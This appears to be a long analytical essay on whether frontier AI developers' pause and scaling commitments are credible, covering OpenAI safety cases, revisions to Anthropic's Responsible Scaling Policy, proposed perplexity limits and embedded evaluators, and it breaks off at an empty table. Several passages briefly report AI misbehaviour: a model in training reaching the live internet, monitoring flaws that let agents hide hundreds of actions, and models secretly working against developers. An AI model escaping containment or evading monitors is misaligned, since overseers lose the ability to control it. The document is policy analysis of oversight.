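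No outsider had confirmed the state of OpenAI's defences either. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported vulnerabilities, including one that let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### Safety cases and reviews between stages

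OpenAI was meanwhile moving its conditions earlier in development. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and that developers now needed tools for the training stage. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model significantly more capable. The company also proposed requiring other developers to do the same before continuing such runs.

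A safety-case rule bars a developer from training a model until it has made the argument for safety, whereas a capability threshold lets training continue until tests suggest danger. The September fault shows how a safety-case rule can produce a clear trigger for stopping a run. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the model reached the internet, the safety case no longer supported the run, and OpenAI stopped it.

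Outsiders learned about that assumption only from the incident report. If OpenAI published the main assumptions of each safety case before a training run, outsiders would know which events should stop the run, even if OpenAI kept the detailed evidence private. However, OpenAI's proposal sets no standard for a sufficient safety case.

In November OpenAI described how a model moves from research, where it has no live internet access, to use by employees and then to customers, with a safety review required before each move. During training OpenAI relies mostly on closed environments and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

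Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of its two reviews without delay, and the results are independent. An observer who knows nothing about the model's progress should estimate a 64% chance of release without delay, while one who knows it has reached internal use should estimate 80%. OpenAI could make its release dates easier to predict by announcing when a model changes stage. The post doesn't specify pass marks, and OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so readers can't count on that internal review happening.

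### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the summer's incidents suggested that more capable agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

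Amodei used "pacing" to mean that developers should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps. Developers would give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

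Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is about as broad as a conditional commitment can be, and it depends on what Anthropic believes. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong.

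### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic had paused some of its higher-risk training in the summer, before either essay. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. If the summer pauses were as ad hoc as he implied, outsiders could not have predicted when they would start or end.

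Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January. The date makes this delay a little easier to follow, although Amodei cited no published threshold for it and Anthropic will extend it if dissatisfied with its progress. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay had already freed staff for security and monitoring and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues by the time he announced it, so it must have been under way for some time.

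That report mentions no earlier announcement of a November start, so outsiders apparently learned the old date and the new one together. This is a serious weakness, because a developer whose schedule slipped for ordinary technical reasons could call the delay a safety measure, and the public could not tell the difference. The work Anthropic reports doing during the delay suggests that this did not happen here, but Anthropic is also the source for that work. A second postponement would be easier to judge because the January date is now public.

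Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes Anthropic's other measure, a trial wait of 14 days before the company uses a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. The fixed length helps forecasters, but it offers less assurance about safety than the pre-training delay, which at least depends on progress. If testers found a serious problem on the thirteenth day, this rule alone would not extend the wait.

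Amodei recommends that a law initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. That initial wait is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. The most likely reason is competition, since a law would also delay Anthropic's American rivals. Amodei defends the shorter wait by arguing that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait over time.

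In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated what these measures would achieve. His figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible.

| Length of the wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
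|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Each wait delays full automation of AI research by roughly the length of the wait, and the later milestone by up to twice that. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement of pre-training causes a delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic loses far less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues in the meantime.

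Lifland considers even the longer wait insufficient, though he sees value in practising the technique. He is probably right if the aim is to postpone dangerous abilities. Anthropic justified the pre-training delay mainly as time to improve security, so the 18,000 repairs are more relevant than the two or three days. But the number of repairs means little without knowing how serious the flaws were.

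Whoever sets a waiting period must also define which models it covers. Amodei's legal version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer that improves its models in many small steps might argue that no single step qualifies. In the estimates for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that every small improvement triggers it. Someone must also decide what counts as helping to build a successor. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data.

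### Limits for every developer

In November OpenAI proposed conditions that would apply to its competitors as well. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on the 22nd that developers measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.70 corresponds to about 2.0.

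OpenAI published its own figures, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a level they will not pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

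Forecasters could track log-perplexity as a single number from model to model and extrapolate it, whereas a test for biological weapons skills gives little warning if a model's score jumps. OpenAI has said it will keep publishing its log-perplexity figures. Developers could also set a limit on log-perplexity before they know what a model can do, which matters if new abilities keep surprising them.

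But perplexity misses much of what makes models dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity even though it greatly increases ability (Mint's *What is perplexity metric*). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Developers also use different test texts and divide words into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which any workable limit would need.

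PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it. The proposal has the form of an if-then commitment but does not yet specify the condition or the response.

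Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on it in an essay published on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed people in intelligence, because even a well-intentioned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would concern whether they can still monitor their models reliably (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

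The essay is just as incomplete. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. They give governments no specific role. They also acknowledge that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. For now, outsiders can see what OpenAI would like the industry to agree on, but the essay gives them no basis for predicting when OpenAI will next stop a training run.

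### Who could confirm a pause

Embedded evaluators are Anthropic's main answer to the complaint that outsiders cannot check its schedule. An evaluator with access to planning documents could confirm that a run was due in November and when it began. Anthropic agreed in October to outside assessment by METR, and Amodei reports that work with embedded evaluators has started.

OpenAI promised similar access in September and signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models as they train. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR and Goodfire are in a good position to notice a stopped run,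 but the tasks OpenAI described do not include announcing one.

The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access Altman originally pledged, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

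These restrictions matter less for confirming a pause than for assessing a model. METR's evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research could have helped competitors, but an evaluator needs to publish only a few dates to show that a run stopped and restarted. Rivals can learn something about a company's plans even from dates, so the evaluator might have to wait a few weeks before publishing them, but the public would still have a record from someone other than the developer.

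Anthropic has not published a standard that evaluators could use to determine whether it should be satisfied in January. To address this problem, Amodei proposes legislation that would let a public authority block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model, which would create a dated record of when training started. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over whether to block a model to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Even if a law took the final decision away from the developer, the decision might not be much easier to predict.

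### Rivals that keep training

A pause by one company may achieve little if others carry on. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports the Washington Post's observation that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

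A shared limit could raise credibility by removing some of that pressure. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that a rival had just released a comparable model reduced a developer's credibility from 0.9 to 0.75. If a shared limit halved that chance, credibility would rise to about 0.83. If it ruled out such a release, credibility would return to 0.9. The gain depends on observers believing that rivals will comply, so verification, which OpenAI's proposals leave open, is essential.

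Amodei also relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's safety practice puts pressure on others to adopt it. Altman almost immediately promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, which suggests that this pressure can work. But its effect was limited, since OpenAI delivered less two months later than he had promised.

Amodei proposes dealing with China through diplomacy and continued export controls. Lifland thinks this is the weakest part of the plan. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow that without an international agreement.

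## How the rules themselves were rewritten

A developer that finds a condition too burdensome can amend it instead of breaking it. Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them after mid-February 2026. Anyone who relies on a framework therefore has to predict both what the rule will be when a model reaches the threshold and whether the developer will follow it.

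Suppose a developer follows whatever rule is in force with probability 0.9, has a 0.3 probability of removing the rule before a model reaches the threshold, and will not wait without the rule. Someone relying on today's text should then expect it to wait with probability 0.63 (0.7 × 0.9). The timing of an amendment also matters. A developer that loosens a rule with a model close to the threshold usually knows what it would give up by following the rule, while one that loosens it years ahead does not yet know. Loosening a rule with that knowledge is the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described.

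### The first policy and its early revisions

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception to that commitment widened. At first Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, dropped the emergency requirement and widened the exception into the competitor clause still in force in 2025.

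Version 2.0 also relaxed several fixed requirements, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a safety margin of six times the effective compute between a tested model and a threshold. It also made a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, instead of an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.

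Other changes in the same version made the rules stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. It also took on the burden of showing that a model was far enough below each threshold, where previously it had relied on tests specified in advance. The new approach was probably safer, since a fixed test can miss a new danger, but its outcome was harder to forecast because there was no longer a particular test for the model to pass.

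Anthropic published a reason for each change. It said, for example, that the three-month cycle had pushed its teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them. Anthropic also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the first policy. Among other things, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0 relaxed both requirements. A three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but a forecaster could have learned from this that Anthropic sometimes responds to a missed requirement by changing it.

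Version 2.1, which followed on 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme and split the AI research threshold in two. Its changelog records that Anthropic had dropped the 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels. The summary on Anthropic's policy page describes the additions but not the dropped promise, so readers had to open the document to find it. Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 protections 52 days after version 2.1.

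### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote concerned insiders, meaning employees and others with access to the company's systems. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop them.

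Anthropic argued that the biological threat behind ASL-3 requires large numbers of people to have an unguarded model. It considered them more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's refusals, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument has some force, but it omits the case of a single thief who publishes the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

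The timing is a bigger problem than the reasoning. Anthropic had been preparing the ASL-3 safeguards for months and must have known roughly how its defences compared with the standard. The changelog does not record whether those defences would have met the earlier wording on 22 May. If they would have, the revision made no practical difference to the launch; otherwise, the "none visible" entry for Opus 4 in the table of release decisions above is true only because Anthropic had changed the text the week before.

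### The end of the pause commitment

In earlier versions, Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund report that the company removed this language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the measures that the company thinks the whole industry needs, but adds, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix about competitors still contains a promise to delay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company will delay as needed if it is clearly ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

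Anthropic explained the change in a post on the same day. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but found that it could rarely show that a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

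Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic rejected the option of defining its later safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, because this would go against the spirit of the policy. It wrote that it preferred to restructure the policy openly before reaching those levels.

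That description fits the security requirements better than it fits AI research. The 2025 policy had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult".

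Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty attached to it. The single replacement was close to the old AI R&D-5, the next threshold up. The practical loss was limited, because Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and had just published one for Opus 4.6. But the company withdrew the duty when it could barely show that the duty did not apply.

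### Roadmaps, reports and outside review

Version 3.0 lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic will do on its own and what it recommends for all developers. If a model could help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. If models can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer secure its weights roughly to RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself promises to work toward that level, including by doing ambitious security research and by keeping comprehensive records of its AI development and searching them for signs of trouble.

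The details of that work are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress. It says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will try not to lower them merely because it cannot reach them.

By 2 April Anthropic had reached two goals, one of which was to launch its security research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached another goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This was to develop an internal method that could find as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, had found together. Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September.

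Such a goal is more useful to a forecaster than the old, largely undefined ASL-4 because it has a date, a measure of success, and a statement that Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of reaching it. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results, and the only penalty for missing one is embarrassment. Anthropic says the old policy spurred its staff to build safeguards by making them a requirement for launching a model. A roadmap goal does not block a launch, so the early successes don't show how hard Anthropic will pursue a goal that conflicts with a release.

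Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models on sale and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report. If their case relies heavily on comparison with the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This is stricter than the 2025 text, which let the two officers go ahead without the consent of either body.

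Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has removed information from the report that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Since version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the reviewers and can also require a review in other cases.

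These reports give outsiders regular information that the earlier policy did not guarantee, but the policy no longer states what follows if the findings are bad. Anthropic could now report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and continue anyway without contradicting its policy.

### Conditions about competitors

Appendix A of the new policy covers three situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar expense, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily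 delay to do so.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the company worries about most. It also requires no delay when Anthropic knows too little about its rivals, which the company expects to happen often. Suppose that when a highly capable model arrives, there is a 20% chance of clear evidence that Anthropic leads and a 10% chance of strong evidence that all its rivals are safe. Anthropic would then have to delay because of missing safeguards in at most 30% of cases.

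Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them in certain conditions. Under the old footnote, Anthropic's requirements stayed in force unless it could point to a reckless rival. Under the appendix, Anthropic has a duty to wait only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so it has no such duty when it knows too little about them. Outsiders know even less about those rivals' unreleased models, so they can rarely tell whether the duty applies.

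The competitor clause that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025 follows the older pattern, in which safeguards stay in force unless a rival is careless. This clause is easier to apply than either of Anthropic's because outsiders can see the rival's release and read OpenAI's announcement of any reduction. But OpenAI added it about two months before warning that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, so it too loosened its rules shortly before they began to constrain it.

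Google DeepMind distinguished company plans from industry recommendations a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. The third version, from September 2025, mainly tightened the framework, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Google DeepMind had fewer commitments to withdraw than Anthropic because it had promised less from the start.

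### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has redefined one threshold repeatedly since February. In version 3.0, it would apply once a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, two very different things. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. If computation and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

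Under version 3.1, the threshold also applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Otherwise, it applies only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic described this on its policy page as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

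Version 3.4, of 8 July, also requires the pace to be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose that record was 10 points a year on some index of ability, that progress without AI would by now have slowed to 6, and that actual progress is 13. That pace is high enough under version 3.1, because it is more than twice 6, but too low under version 3.4, which requires 20.

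Anthropic argued that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, because if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue as before. This is a sensible distinction, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But the company made the change while its research was already accelerating, and four months later it found that it had met the revised threshold.

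METR had left that question open. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that a second amendment, filed on 10 November, announced that it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. On 9 November, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

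As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But together they make it hard to tell which duties now apply. The rule on outside review applies to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic doubts that Mythos 5.2 has. The duty to delay also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it could already be in force, but only if the company has clear evidence of a lead.

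When Amodei announced a delay to pre-training 20 days after the filing, Anthropic had already met a published threshold, so its policy may have contributed more to the delay than the public explanation suggested. Without clear evidence of a lead, however, the policy did not require Anthropic to wait.

The threshold for new kinds of biological weapon also changed. Until May, it covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model has to be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model that greatly helps a team without replacing a specialist would no longer meet the threshold, though it might have before. The only reason given in the changelog is that the revision tracks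 the threat better.

### Notice, approval and timing

Anthropic's public log dates each revision to the day it took effect, so outsiders apparently had no time to comment or adjust beforehand. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to publish a new version before it took effect, but by version 3.1, publishing it the same day was enough. The board still approves changes after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. The changelogs give reasons for changes but don't record votes or objections. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, which helps readers who would not otherwise compare versions.

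| Revision | Main changes | How near the threshold was | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer test interval and wider competitor clause; new AI research threshold | Seven months before the first ASL-3 release | Mostly loosening well before a threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped; thresholds added | 52 days before the first ASL-3 release | Loosening close to a threshold, with some tightening |
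| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release | Loosening close to a threshold |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment and AI R&D-4 removed; roadmap and Risk Reports added | Two weeks after Anthropic found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out | Loosening close to a threshold, with more disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold redefined; freedom to pause spelled out | Unclear | Mostly clarification |
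| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust gains power over outside review | Not applicable | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons redefined | Unclear | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold raised; redactions disclosed | Four months before Anthropic met it | Loosening close to a threshold, with some tightening |

Four of the eight revisions loosened the rules when a threshold was close, so the current text was a poor guide. This count calls for some caution, because by 2026 Anthropic's models were almost always near some threshold, and nearly any amendment would have come near one. Developers also learn most about a rule's flaws when they are about to apply it. Partly for the same reason, the Federal Reserve dropped its unemployment threshold when unemployment was 6.7% and had almost reached it.

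Advance notice would reduce the suspicion. If Anthropic had to publish each loosening 90 days before it took effect, it could still correct mistakes, but it could not have changed the insider rule in the week before a launch. Forecasters would also know that the current text would hold for the next three months.

OpenAI did give a kind of notice in August 2026, when it announced that it was rewriting its framework before it had a new text to show. The announcement came 12 days after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so this revision, too, came when a model was at or near a threshold. Since then OpenAI has described parts of its new approach in separate posts, including safety cases before training runs and reviews between stages of development. Most of these additions are stricter than the 2025 framework. Whether the revision is stricter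 overall depends on what happens to the instruction to "halt further development" at Critical, which OpenAI had applied only in part.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer argued for if-then commitments, led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the critic thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky came to think that specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. His primer had already suggested an escape clause for competition, so he changed his mind less about rivals than about fixed conditions.

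Anthropic argues that the old conditions created a bad incentive. If crossing a threshold may force a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it, and the public then gets a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic also argues that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and can no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

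According to thezvi, the change still breaks promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep them, but thinks it must accept the consequences. In his view, the change makes it harder for people to trust Anthropic's later promises and for developers and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company's judgement.

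Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they note that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise and explained why.

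They still have serious reservations. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a scandal, and a pause would have been strong evidence that Anthropic thought the danger was real. If Anthropic now finds the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report but justifies release anyway, the effect will not be the same. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding reports and a roadmap like Anthropic's. They think Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

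Some of this disagreement is about facts. Anyone can check that the old text contained both a public commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards and an escape clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, many readers nonetheless took the pause to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. If employees privately assured people that it was binding, messages from the time could prove it, but the published versions could not. Whether a pause by one developer alone would reduce risk is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer because it depends on how rivals would respond, and no leading developer has tried a long pause.

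There is still disagreement about what Anthropic's promise committed it to. Anthropic always called its policy a living document and published a procedure for amending it. On one view, it therefore promised only to follow the version in force, and it kept that promise by amending the text properly. On the other, a company's promise to stop even when stopping hurts its business is worthless if the company may withdraw it for that reason. The second view fits better with how Anthropic presented the policy, since the policy could not have reassured people worried about competition if Anthropic was free to drop the commitment under competitive pressure.

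The claim that later promises are now worth less does not depend on settling this. Suppose observers think a developer is committed with probability 0.6. If they think a committed developer would make such an amendment with probability 0.2 and an opportunist with probability 0.6, the amendment lowers their estimate to about 0.33 (0.12 / 0.36). If they think circumstances would have driven either kind to make it, their estimate stays at 0.6. Karnofsky's argument about rivals supports the second assumption. The timing of the amendments supports the first, as does Anthropic's decision to remove the pause when it could have asked for time-limited relief.

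Mathur reported that Anthropic postponed a training run nine months after dropping its promise to pause. The company will evidently wait at times without having promised to. But nobody could have predicted that delay from the February policy, and Anthropic remains free to decide differently next time.

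## What investors and users expected: prices, filings, surveys and forecasts

Anthropic's shares began trading on a public stock market on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run, and its share price rose 16% in a day. The rise may not mean that investors welcomed the delay, because several other things happened that day and Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in October.

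### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to estimate how a piece of news changed a company's value. They compare the share's actual return with the return they would have expected from the market's movement alone. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return over the period, and Rm is the return on a market index. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the index, and α is the share's average return when the index does not move. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. If the index rises 2% in a day, the share's expected return is 3%. If the share actually rises 5%, its abnormal return is 2%.

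Researchers estimate α and β from ordinary trading before the event, often over 100 days or more. They also check how much the share price usually moves, since an abnormal return of 2% means little if the price often moves 3% on days without news. Where possible, they average the results for many similar announcements so that the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

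*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped roughly 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on the German site aktiencheck.de, gave a smaller opening rise of 5.3%, from the previous trading day's close of $91.88 to $96.71. It reported that the shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, and that the company's market value grew by around $190 billion to nearly $1.42 trillion.

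By early afternoon in New York, the share was up 10.5% and the Nasdaq Composite was up 1.2%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). The simplest calculation sets α to 0 and β to 1, which gives an abnormal return of 9.3%. With a β of 2, it would be 8.1%.

Nobody could estimate β properly, because the share had only five daily returns before the announcement. On 24 November it fell 6.6% while the Nasdaq fell 1.4% (finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026)). That day alone suggests a β of nearly 5, which would reduce the abnormal return on 30 November to about 5%. A day earlier the share had fallen while most of the market rose, which suggests a negative β.

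The first days of trading were also unusual. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO bank closed position meant to stabilize stock* reported that on the second day, during a wider fall in technology shares, the bank responsible for supporting the price closed the position that allowed it to do so. The rounded prices in the table below are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Closing price | Change | Other events |
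|---|---|---|---|
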